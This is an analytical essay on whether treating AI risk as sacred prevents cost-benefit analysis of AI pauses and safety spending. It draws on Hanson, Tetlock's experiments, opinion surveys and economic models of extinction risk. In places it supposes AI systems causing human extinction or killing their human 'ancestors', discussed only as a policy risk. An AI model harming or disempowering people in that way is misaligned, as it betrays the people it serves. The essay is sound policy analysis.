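# Does treating AI risk as sacred block cost–benefit analysis of AI policy?

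## Hanson's theory of the sacred and what it implies for AI risk

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, holds that people make poor decisions about the things they treat as sacred. He calls a thing sacred when people who value it set it apart, idealize it and forbid trading it for ordinary goods. This includes non-religious things such as medicine, democracy, the environment and romantic love. Applied to artificial intelligence, the theory suggests that people who fear an AI catastrophe may refuse to weigh the downsides of preventing one, and may therefore back policies that a cost–benefit analysis would reject.

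One such policy is a pause in AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down AI development, as EconoTimes reported in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Campaigners for a pause want governments to go further and ban training any AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator like the one that approves new medicines. A ban would give researchers time to make AI safer, but it would also delay whatever treatments, discoveries and income the banned models would have produced.

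Cost–benefit analysis compares policies by adding up their expected gains and losses in a common unit, usually money. A policy's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh a near-certain gain. With AI, the loss at issue is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

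Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. The economist Tim Harford quoted the figure in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), where he was somewhat scornful of the habit of making up such numbers. Suppose the chance is exactly 10% and a pause would lower it to 9%. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would save about 80 million lives in expectation. An analyst would weigh those lives against lost income and the deaths of people waiting for treatments that AI would have found sooner. Economists have modeled this tradeoff, and every input is open to dispute. But the calculation requires putting numbers on both sides, and Hanson's theory offers an explanation for why people may be unwilling to do that.

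### How the theory works

Hanson became interested in the sacred out of professional frustration. In *The Sacred. with Arnold Brooks*, an episode of his podcast with Callard, he recalled that economists' proposals for better institutions, which often involve money, kept meeting the objection that something sacred stood in the way. His talk *Deflecting The Sacred* discussed the same obstacle and gave democracy, family and religion as examples of things it makes hard to reform.

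Hanson (2023), in *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, began by listing 68 things that people report as going along with sacredness, and grouped them into seven themes. People value sacred things highly, and they show it in their emotions and actions. Groups bind together by sharing a view of them. People set sacred things apart from everything else, and idealize them as simpler and purer than other things. They make decisions about the sacred by feeling and distrust calculation. Ordinary objects can also become sacred through contact with an abstract ideal, as a flag does. The ban on tradeoffs follows from setting sacred things apart. It applies to tradeoffs with money and also to tradeoffs between sacred things, which are not supposed to conflict with each other. Hanson offers all of these as tendencies, and he accepts that things can be more or less sacred.

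He combines two older ideas to explain the list. The first comes from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who argued that a shared view of the sacred binds a group together. That would explain why groups value sacred things and make a show of doing so, but not why they would also need to idealize them or avoid thinking about them in numbers.

Hanson draws on construal level theory, a body of psychological research on how distance affects thought. Things can be distant in time or space, socially distant, or just unlikely. According to the theory, people think about close things in detail and about distant things in the abstract, using a few broad descriptions. Hanson calls these styles near mode and far mode. In near mode people notice complications and calculate, while in far mode they go by intuition, apply simple principles and sort things into a few categories. The division makes sense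 as a way of saving effort, because close things usually matter more and are more worth thinking about in detail.

People care a great deal about sacred things, yet oddly they still think about them in far mode. Hanson explains this by the need to agree. Suppose one member of a group is ill and another is well. The patient sees the treatment up close and in detail, while the healthy friend sees it from a distance, so they may well disagree about what the patient should do. If both look at it from a distance, they will agree. A group held together by shared judgments therefore gains when everyone takes the distant view, including those close enough to see the details. Members also know that others will judge their choices from outside, which gives them another reason to see those choices as an outsider would. Agreeing in this way makes their judgment worse, because they apply their crudest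 style of thinking to the things that matter most to them.

Hanson told Callard and Brooks that construal level theory had "very robust experimental results". The theory has since done badly in a large test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Participants filled in a questionnaire that measures whether people think of an action in terms of its purpose or its concrete steps, and the researchers varied how distant the action was. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with an original 0.55, and unlikeliness had an effect of 0.03. Social distance had an effect in the wrong direction, which vanished once the researchers corrected for differences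 in how positive the abstract and concrete answers sounded.

The experiments relied on a single questionnaire and did not measure later effects on behaviour, so they do not conclusively refute construal level theory. They also are not evidence against Hanson's list of correlates or Durkheim's idea. Groups may well avoid calculating about sacred things in order to stay in agreement. But construal level theory gave independent support to "seeing from afar" as a mechanism, and without that support the phrase is closer to a metaphor.

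### Medicine, and what sacredness may be good for

Medicine is Hanson's main example of the damage. By his figures, the United States spends 18% of its GDP on it. He interprets randomized trials that gave some people more medical care than others as evidence that the extra care did almost nothing for their health. Yet patients seldom ask how well a treatment works, or what their doctor stands to gain by recommending it. They sort treatments into good and bad, and feel that everyone should get the good ones whatever the cost. Nations, employers and families buy most medical care on behalf of their members, which Hanson takes as a sign that the care expresses loyalty to the group. On the podcast, he said that treating something as sacred generally leads people to do more of it but get less of it per unit of effort.

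Hanson's medical example is weaker than his argument needs. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the trials. Insurance alone would lead people to accept treatment without asking the price, and patients have good reason to defer to doctors, who know more than they do. Still, the example makes his claim precise. He predicts that sacralization, the process by which a group comes to treat something as sacred, raises spending and lowers what the spending achieves. The people who care most about health should mind the second effect most.

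They might accept it if sacredness served a purpose that calculation cannot. Arnold Brooks, who teaches ancient philosophy at the University of Chicago, suggested to Hanson that it does, by keeping people from getting distracted during very long projects. Hanson said he had not thought of this, but gave an example. A student who weighed up the value of every class and exam might lose heart, while one who regards education as sacred carries on to the degree. Agnes Callard, the philosopher who hosts the podcast with him, added that without a sense of the sacred, people might not pursue their grandest projects at all, let alone more efficiently. Hanson thought this went too far. He replied that people would be less committed and quit earlier, and that sometimes they should, as with some unhappy marriages.

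A similar defence applies to public goods, the benefits that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide them. For example, a government that commanded an army and treated free elections as one good among many would often find strong reasons to stay in office. It would also expect its opponents to reason the same way and to act first. Elections may survive because most people refuse to make that calculation. A follower of Hanson can answer that a society could value democracy highly and still protect it better by treating its protection as an engineering problem. Hanson himself does not want to abolish the sacred. He told Callard and Brooks that intellectual inquiry is sacred to him, and he admitted that he could not justify all of its rules by calculation.

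The defence has some force for AI. If safety depends on rival companies and governments keeping an agreement that each is tempted to break, a commitment that nobody is willing to reopen could be worth some loss of accuracy. But deciding how much loss to accept requires a cost–benefit analysis, which someone must be willing to do at least once.

### What the theory predicts for AI risk

Hanson does not appear to have called AI risk sacred himself, so anyone who applies his theory of the sacred to it is joining two bodies of work that he has mostly kept apart. His own biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, mentions the theory and his writing on AI risk as separate pieces of recent work. His blog, *Overcoming Bias*, ran separate posts a day apart, one inviting readers to imagine a future without AI and the other about the sacred. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued against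 working on AI risk so early, because people would know more about the problem later and resources spent on it now had other uses. By 2023 he was also explaining why people are afraid of AI, but he attributed the fear to causes other than sacredness. In his essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, excerpted in Panickssery (2023), he put it down partly to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly to a fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

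If Hanson's theory applies to AI risk, the sacred thing would have to be human survival, or the safety that protects it, since nobody values a catastrophe. People who held safety sacred would refuse to put a price on it. If asked how much economic growth they would give up to cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would resent the question, much as people in experiments resent taboo tradeoffs, which are exchanges of something sacred for money or another ordinary good. They would sort AI models into safe and unsafe rather than by degree of risk, and would rather ban everything above a threshold than impose a fee that rose with the danger. They would fear slippery slopes, because they would see any exception as a breach of a boundary, however little harm it did. They would also dislike mixing profit with safety, so they would consider a company that made money from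 AI unfit to judge AI's safety, whatever the company's record.

The example of medicine also suggests that people who held safety sacred would judge safety work by the effort and devotion put into it, and show little interest in finding out which measures reduce risk most for the money. This prediction may matter most for policy. Hanson also expects people to rely more on metaphor and emotional tone, and less on literal meaning, when they discuss sacred subjects than when they discuss ordinary ones.

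Most of this behaviour has other possible explanations. An inspector can check a fixed threshold more easily than a sliding scale. Exempting one company in a race gives its rivals a reason to demand the same, so fear of a slippery slope can be justified. Suspicion of profit makes economic sense when a company keeps the earnings and everyone shares the danger. People would tend to think abstractly about AI catastrophe anyway, because until recently it was distant in time and seemed improbable to most people. Someone who had weighed the tradeoffs carefully could still want a strict ban. Better evidence of sacralization would be people holding on to a rule after learning that a cheaper one gives the same safety, or objecting to comparing the two at all.

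Effective altruists, whom Brooks brought up, fit the theory badly. Their movement tries to do the most good by calculation and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. As Brooks described their rhetoric, they claim to honour human well-being more deeply than others do because they take the trouble to calculate. Hanson answered that this is exactly what other people dislike about them. That may be true, but it concerns the public's view of charity, so the movement's own habits remain a possible counterexample.

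Even if these predictions came true, they would not show that the danger is small. Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Fear of predators evolved because there were predators, and a person who instinctively fears powerful strangers may still have met a dangerous one. The same objection applies to Hanson's explanation by prejudice and to critics who describe AI safety as a religion. The prejudice explanation also fits poorly with the fact that many of the people most worried about AI care about the welfare of AI systems and have no objection to minds made of silicon. Such explanations can still affect how much weight a group's agreement deserves. If its members would profess the same high risk whatever the evidence, their agreement is poor evidence of the risk, and an outsider has to examine their arguments directly. This applies equally to groups that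 are proud of their optimism.

### Hanson's own case against a pause

Hanson opposes a pause, but the argument he published in 2026 rests on history, not on sacredness. Over the last few centuries, the world has gone through many huge changes, most of them unprecedented by some measure. The people who resisted each one had generally welcomed earlier changes and could describe a scenario in which the new one led to enormous losses. They often blocked a change in some large region for a time, and Hanson says those regions fared badly on average. He grants that each change probably carried some risk of huge losses, but he argues that anyone who wants to block the next one needs concrete reasons to expect it to turn out worse than the record suggests.

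He then considers reasons people give for treating AI as an exception, such as that AIs will be more powerful than earlier inventions, that they might lie, that change will come faster, or that they are a new alien species. He rejects the last reason because he sees AIs as humanity's descendants. Developers make them by distilling human writing, so he argues that they inherit human values, including some respect for their ancestors. He accepts most of the other differences as real but does not see why they make AI an exception, since earlier big changes also brought unprecedented differences.

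Hanson allows that such descendants might kill their ancestors, but says only that this is hardly to be expected. To make a cost–benefit case, he would also have to say how unlikely it is and how a pause would change the odds. People do not normally expect an event with a one-in-ten chance, yet a one-in-ten chance of extinction would dominate almost any calculation of expected value.

The historical record has other weaknesses as a guide to a worldwide pause. When one region blocks a change, part of the harm comes from falling behind neighbours that carry on with it. In a global pause, no region would fall behind in this way. People everywhere would still forgo the benefits, but the regional cases don't isolate that loss. The record may also make change in general look better than it is, because opponents with a good case sometimes block a change permanently, and the disaster they prevented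 is never counted. Nor can the record include a change that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to write it down.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from a writer who remained worried, quotes Hanson's own forecast that the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, and may then double every few months. It now doubles about every fifteen years. If the economy changed that fast, people would have far less time to notice and correct mistakes than they had with earlier technologies.

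Hanson's argument about how a pause would work is stronger. Supporters of a pause imagine a body that holds AI back until it judges the technology safe, then lets it proceed. Hanson knows of no committee that has ever done this. Committees with the power to block a change have typically kept blocking it until outside forces overruled them. Nuclear power is the usual example, but it is disputed because opponents held the industry well below its potential without stopping it. The United States, China and France all run dozens of reactors. The forum user wolajacy, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), gives an economic reason why a temporary pause on AI might become permanent. Recent progress has depended on a rapid build-up of investment. If a pause ends that build-up, investors may not come back, and AI would then advance only as fast as computer chips improve. wolajacy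 thinks that never developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

Hanson is also alarmed by the powers that a global pause would require. A body able to stop AI development everywhere would need authority over every government and company with enough chips, and a cost–benefit analysis should count the chance that somebody abuses that authority. His remaining objection is that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. This is probably too strong for the kind of pause that campaigners describe. Researchers could keep studying existing models, which they are far from understanding, though they could not study the dangers of models that nobody had built.

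Hanson accepts two more limited measures instead of a pause. He would set up insurance against job loss and use legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, to modestly discourage the worse scenarios. Both put a price on harm and let development continue. Private insurers might struggle to cover job loss, because AI could put a great many people out of work at the same time, and an insurer can only pay if most of its customers are not claiming. Liability works by making developers afraid of having to pay. It could make them more careful about accidents after which victims could still sue, and some of those accidents might serve as warnings of larger ones. It does much less to deter extinction, because no court would be left to make developers pay.

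## Evidence on whether people refuse to trade off AI risk

Experiments show that some tradeoffs make people angry, and surveys find that a minority of Americans oppose certain uses of AI whatever the benefits. Neither result is about AI catastrophe. The evidence on that comes mostly from debates over slowing AI down, where many safety advocates discuss costs and quantities more readily than Hanson's theory would suggest.

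### Experiments on taboo tradeoffs

The standard experiments on taboo tradeoffs come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, defined a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. They expected people to be outraged at anyone who considered such a comparison, even someone who then did the right thing.

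In their first experiment, 127 undergraduates from campus political groups judged things that people might buy and sell. Some were routine purchases, such as food, a house or a lawyer's services. Others were things Americans could not legally trade, such as votes, organs for transplant and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 4.48 at the taboo trades and 2.68 at the routine ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo trades, but libertarians hardly minded them. Only 12 participants were libertarians, but the result fits the idea that each group has its own taboos. A tradeoff that offends most voters may not offend AI researchers, and vice versa.

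The second experiment compared taboo tradeoffs with what Tetlock calls tragic ones, which set one sacred value against another. In it, 228 people read a story about a hospital manager who must decide whether a five-year-old boy gets a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, the hospital had one liver and a second boy needed it just as badly. The researchers also varied what the manager chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

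When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money for the hospital, the taboo decision, average outrage was 5.41 if he kept the money and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. In the tragic version, where he had to choose between Johnny and another boy, it was 3.72 if he saved Johnny and 3.81 if he saved the other boy. People were angrier when Robert thought for a long time about the taboo decision (4.48) than when he decided quickly (3.23), but less angry when he thought for a long time about the tragic one (3.18, against 4.37 for a quick decision). Even when he saved Johnny, people judged him more harshly if he had hesitated over the money.

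Some of this anger may not come from taboo. US regulators at the time valued a life saved at well over $1 million, so an economist would probably have told Robert to pay for the transplant too. The effect of hesitation is harder to explain this way, because the outcome was the same whether or not he hesitated. That effect is the experiment's best evidence that people object to the weighing itself.

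The results support Hanson's claim that people resent putting a price on sacred things. They fit less well with his claim that the ban on tradeoffs also covers conflicts between two sacred things, because people in the experiment thought more highly of a manager who agonized over choosing between the two boys.

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reported that people often accept a taboo tradeoff once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. Robert's million dollars could be redescribed this way, since better equipment and better doctors also save lives.

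A pause in AI development can be framed as a taboo tradeoff between economic growth and human survival, or as a tragic one between patients who die waiting for a cure and people who might die in a catastrophe. Tetlock's results suggest that people would want long and careful deliberation about the tragic tradeoff. Opponents of a pause already tend to frame it that way, so if Tetlock is right, the sacredness of survival should not stop their audience from listening. This is an extrapolation, because his participants were not judging AI or a small chance of an enormous loss.

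Tetlock also tested whether taboos rest on beliefs about consequences. As the economist Bryan Caplan writes in *Tetlock and Taboo*, 90% of the people surveyed opposed markets in organs and in adoption. Tetlock asked for their reasons and revised the hypothetical case to address those reasons, and 60% still opposed the markets. Some of the opposition therefore depended on consequences, but most did not, unless people disbelieved the revised case.

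### Opposition to ordinary uses of AI

Simon Friis and James Riley later tried a similar method on AI, surveying 2,357 US adults for an October 2025 working paper. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* discusses the paper. Participants rated a sample from 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was at the time and then imagining an AI that did the job better than humans and at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations in the first rating to 58% in the second.

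For a few jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, better AI performance made no difference to support for automation. Friis and Riley describe these as a small group in a labour market that is otherwise open to AI. That may slightly overstate the openness, since 42% of occupations still lacked support for automation even when the machine was better and cheaper. But the main finding is that much of the resistance to AI disappears when people believe it works.

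*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports more stubborn opposition. In representative samples of Americans, between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on whether it was used for applications such as art, chatbots, legal tools or romantic companions. Most of these opponents indicated that their view did not depend on the consequences or the amount of the activity. For the least unpopular application, such absolute opponents may be only a few per cent of the public, and an earlier abstract of the paper notes that most participants did not oppose using AI at all.

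People can easily say in a survey that nothing would change their minds, so the researchers invited some participants back, 75 and 573 days later, to do a task in which using AI could help them. People whose earlier moral opposition was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less, so the survey answers did partly reflect behavior. The researchers also found that people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms. This makes it harder to infer motives from a policy debate, because someone who argues about costs and risks may still have an objection that no change in either would alter.

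Both studies concern ordinary uses of AI, and there is reason to doubt that their findings apply to catastrophic risk. A person who would still oppose AI therapists after seeing proof that they were safe must have a reason other than risk, presumably that they hold something like care between humans sacred. Someone who fears that AI will cause extinction might have no objection to AI therapists.

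Surveys about weapons come closer to matters of life and death. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, asked people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper says that its questions measure moral principle, so the answers don't show how far opposition depends on outcomes. People who agree with "never" in a questionnaire may well accept such a machine after learning that it kills fewer bystanders. To test this, a survey would have to vary things such as civilian harm or the weapon's performance.

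Polls about extinction from AI show little sign that the public treats the risk as sacred. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI as a top issue. According to Hanson, people show through their emotions and actions that they value a sacred thing, and these voters apparently do not. They may be thinking about extinction so abstractly that their answers mean little.

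*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in several countries, found that citizens generally put safety before innovation. The preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. People may be weighing the danger and wanting more protection when they see more of it, or a general dislike of AI may make them both rate the danger higher and want stricter rules. A general preference for safety also does not show how much innovation people would give up for it.

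### The charge that AI safety is a religion

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that concern about AI risk had developed into a cult, and he placed it in a long Western tradition of movements that expect an apocalypse. His firm invests in AI companies, which stand to lose from strict regulation. He could still be right, but he was describing the movement from outside, as an opponent, and he did not measure how many of its members think this way.

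Amodei's criticism carries more weight because he also fears the risks of AI. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He thought that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through social media. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, which he thought made a backlash inevitable.

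Amodei said in the same passage that many people had thought about AI risk soberly for years, so he was not accusing the whole safety camp, and he named none of the people he did accuse. He also has a stake in the debate, because Anthropic would have to obey any rules the campaigners won. His definition conflates two different things. Someone can reason their way to the conclusion that catastrophe is nearly certain, and the way to answer them is to find the mistake in their argument.

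In 2026, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who fear AI catastrophe discuss it, praised a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom but expected it to be poorly received. The paper is about the best time to launch superintelligence, and it counts the people who would die while waiting for it. The commenter, who favours faster development, said Bostrom had broken a major taboo in the community by pointing out that a pause would probably lead to the deaths of many people now living, including readers' own parents.

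One reader did begin by saying that this was not a serious argument. When the commenter objected, the reader apologized and argued in detail that Bostrom admits a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would make a long wait much more attractive, but never estimates how likely one is. Another reader accepted that slower medical progress could cost lives but objected to the word "harm", arguing that a government that delays a cure is less to blame than a factory that emits a carcinogen. Others noted that fast AI development also threatens people alive today, for example through mass unemployment.

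These replies do not read much like a defense of a taboo. The dispute about the word "harm" comes closest, because it is about how opponents may describe the cost, but even that reader was willing to count that cost. Still, one thread cannot show what a large community will tolerate, and anyone who found the subject offensive could have stayed out of it.

### How safety advocates discuss the cost of slowing down

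Elsewhere on LessWrong, users have discussed how large a cut in existential risk would justify delaying AI by a year. One, who thought that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk, put the break-even point at about 0.1 percentage points. Another thought that ordinary values implied a figure closer to 1 percentage point, because people spend so much more on health care than on preventing extinction. Both were willing to trade some safety for earlier AI, which people who held safety sacred would refuse to do.

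Publishing a probability is weaker evidence of a willingness to trade, because a person can think the chance of catastrophe is 50% and still refuse to say what sacrifice would be too great to prevent it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Nate Soares, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers answering a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares report both figures and attribute the gap partly to the audience being self-selected, so they are evidently willing to have the belief compared with other estimates.

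Amodei considers the downsides of delay in his proposals to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September call for a slowdown, he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. He still opposes a general pause because he thinks AI has great benefits and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

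Other people worried about AI promptly estimated how long his measures would delay superintelligence. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

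Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group's response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), called his essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

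This goes against the prediction that people who held safety sacred would show little interest in what safety work achieves. After a company made a visible sacrifice, some of the people most worried about AI calculated that it had achieved very little. However, their estimates cover only the benefit, measured in days of delay, and a full analysis would also need to include the downsides of each day.

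Many employees of AI companies have asked for something short of a slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted society to have the option of buying time, and their statement began by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future. People may have signed it for many reasons, but it describes a slowdown as something to use if needed.

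In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls for a halt to AI development. He compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, with no idea where the edge is, and thinks the driver needs to stop the car. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down from 90 km/h to about 50, but after reading the second he thought the proposed speed was closer to 85.

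If the car could go over the edge at any speed and waiting for the fog to lift does little harm, any sensible calculation favors stopping, so a driver who stopped would not be treating anything as sacred. But the comparison assumes that nobody in the car urgently needs to get anywhere. Amodei's essays begin with people who have urgent needs, and a large part of the disagreement is over how much those needs should count.

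Lifland also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have development resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040.

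A demand for a halt is therefore poor evidence by itself that someone holds safety sacred. To find out, a study would have to change people's estimates. Someone who had weighed the costs and benefits should drop the demand if convinced that the risk was one in a billion or that a halt would not reduce it, whereas someone who held safety sacred would keep demanding a halt.

Lifland's plan passes a version of this test because it changes with China's behaviour. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky are a harder case because they propose a treaty with no end date. But they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, which suggests that they object to the present level of risk but would accept a lower one.

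### Whether accelerationists treat progress as sacred

The same test applies to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was a form of murder. He also listed existential risk as one name for what he saw as a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. This is the moral outrage that Tetlock measured, aimed at people who want to slow down. An accusation of murder does not encourage anyone to ask how many people a catastrophe might kill, or how likely it would have to be for delay to prevent more deaths than it causes.

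Andreessen may hold progress sacred, but his investments would also give him a reason to write this way, and a manifesto is an unlikely place for a careful statement of tradeoffs. He also does not speak for everyone who opposes a pause. The commenter who complained of a taboo on LessWrong admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, so a high enough risk would presumably change the commenter's mind. But the commenter did refuse one tradeoff, which some advocates of caution accept: giving so much weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the future that the interests of everyone alive today hardly count. The commenter called this ghastly and would reject it even if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

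## What explicit cost–benefit models of AI catastrophe find

Several researchers have done the cost–benefit calculation that people avoid, according to Hanson's theory. Their models generally support spending far more on safety than governments do now, even when they count only people alive today. But some also favor launching superintelligence despite a high risk of extinction, because it might extend people's lives.

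### What a small cut in risk is worth

These calculations need a price for a lower risk of death, so economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in that risk, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate it by asking people directly or by measuring the extra pay for dangerous work. US agencies use figures of around $10 million or more.

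Suppose a safety program would reduce the chance that all 330 million Americans die by 0.1 percentage points. It would save 330,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million per life. That is $10,000 per American, so the program would be worth funding if it cost less than that.

The size of the cut depends on how large the risk is and what share of it the program removes. To achieve the cut in the example, the program has to remove only a hundredth of a 10% risk, but a tenth of a 1% risk. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million should pay no more than $3.3 billion to eliminate it.

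The method is less reliable for large risks, because its evidence comes from how people trade money against risks of around 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

### Why more spending does not depend on future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider events that would kill at least five billion people, and take most of their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next century, Ord put the risk at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war, which combine to about 17%. If the risk is the same every decade, the average American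 has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The program they price would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to pandemic defenses, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion.

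They assume that the program would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because some people would survive such a catastrophe, this saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. They then choose figures that count against the program, valuing a life at only $7 million and discounting later benefits at a steep 7% a year. The benefits still come to $646 billion, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. On assumptions they find more reasonable, including a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

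A cut of 0.5 points is optimistic, since it would remove more than a quarter of the risk they estimate for the decade. But on their least favorable figures, the program would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of that risk.

Shulman and Thornley answer the objection that nobody knows these probabilities by arguing that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because their conclusion often holds as long as the risk is above some low value. For pandemics, they also give an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented events. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

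AI has no comparable record, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. But the AI part of the program is cheap. On their least favorable figures, $10 billion would be well spent if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should be a main concern in deciding what to do now, defend this spending differently. They argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living good lives, so avoiding it is worth almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this argument would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not keep it in office. Such a government might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut Social Security and medical care to pay for them.

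They also think longtermists would gain little from it, because the best ways of reducing existential risk already pass an ordinary cost–benefit test and further measures achieve less. Suppose the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak leads to extinction. Either measure alone would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

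Shulman and Thornley argue that politicians haven't adopted the program, even though it is so cost-effective, because few voters know about the risks and anyone who campaigns for it bears much of the burden but gets a tiny part of the benefit. They hope longtermists will do the campaigning. To reassure everyone else, they say, longtermists should commit to cost–benefit analysis in politics and seek funding for things like refuges for survivors only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would come to $1.65 billion a year. The proposal's weak point is that voters might not trust the commitment, since people who think the far future matters overwhelmingly would have a strong reason to break it once they had power.

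The argument for safety research and wastewater monitoring does not extend to a pause in AI development, because those measures leave the benefits of AI intact. Shulman and Thornley themselves list missed cures among the burdens of very cautious regulation.

### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed those benefits against the danger. In the first of his two models, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use it, and should stop when consumption reaches a level c* at which

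v(c*) = g/δ

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra purchases then matter less to them relative to staying alive.

If the annual risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI until the value of life, v, has risen from 6 to 10. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and society should never start because v is already 6. Jones says both figures are made up, and chose them to show how much the answer depends on the risk.

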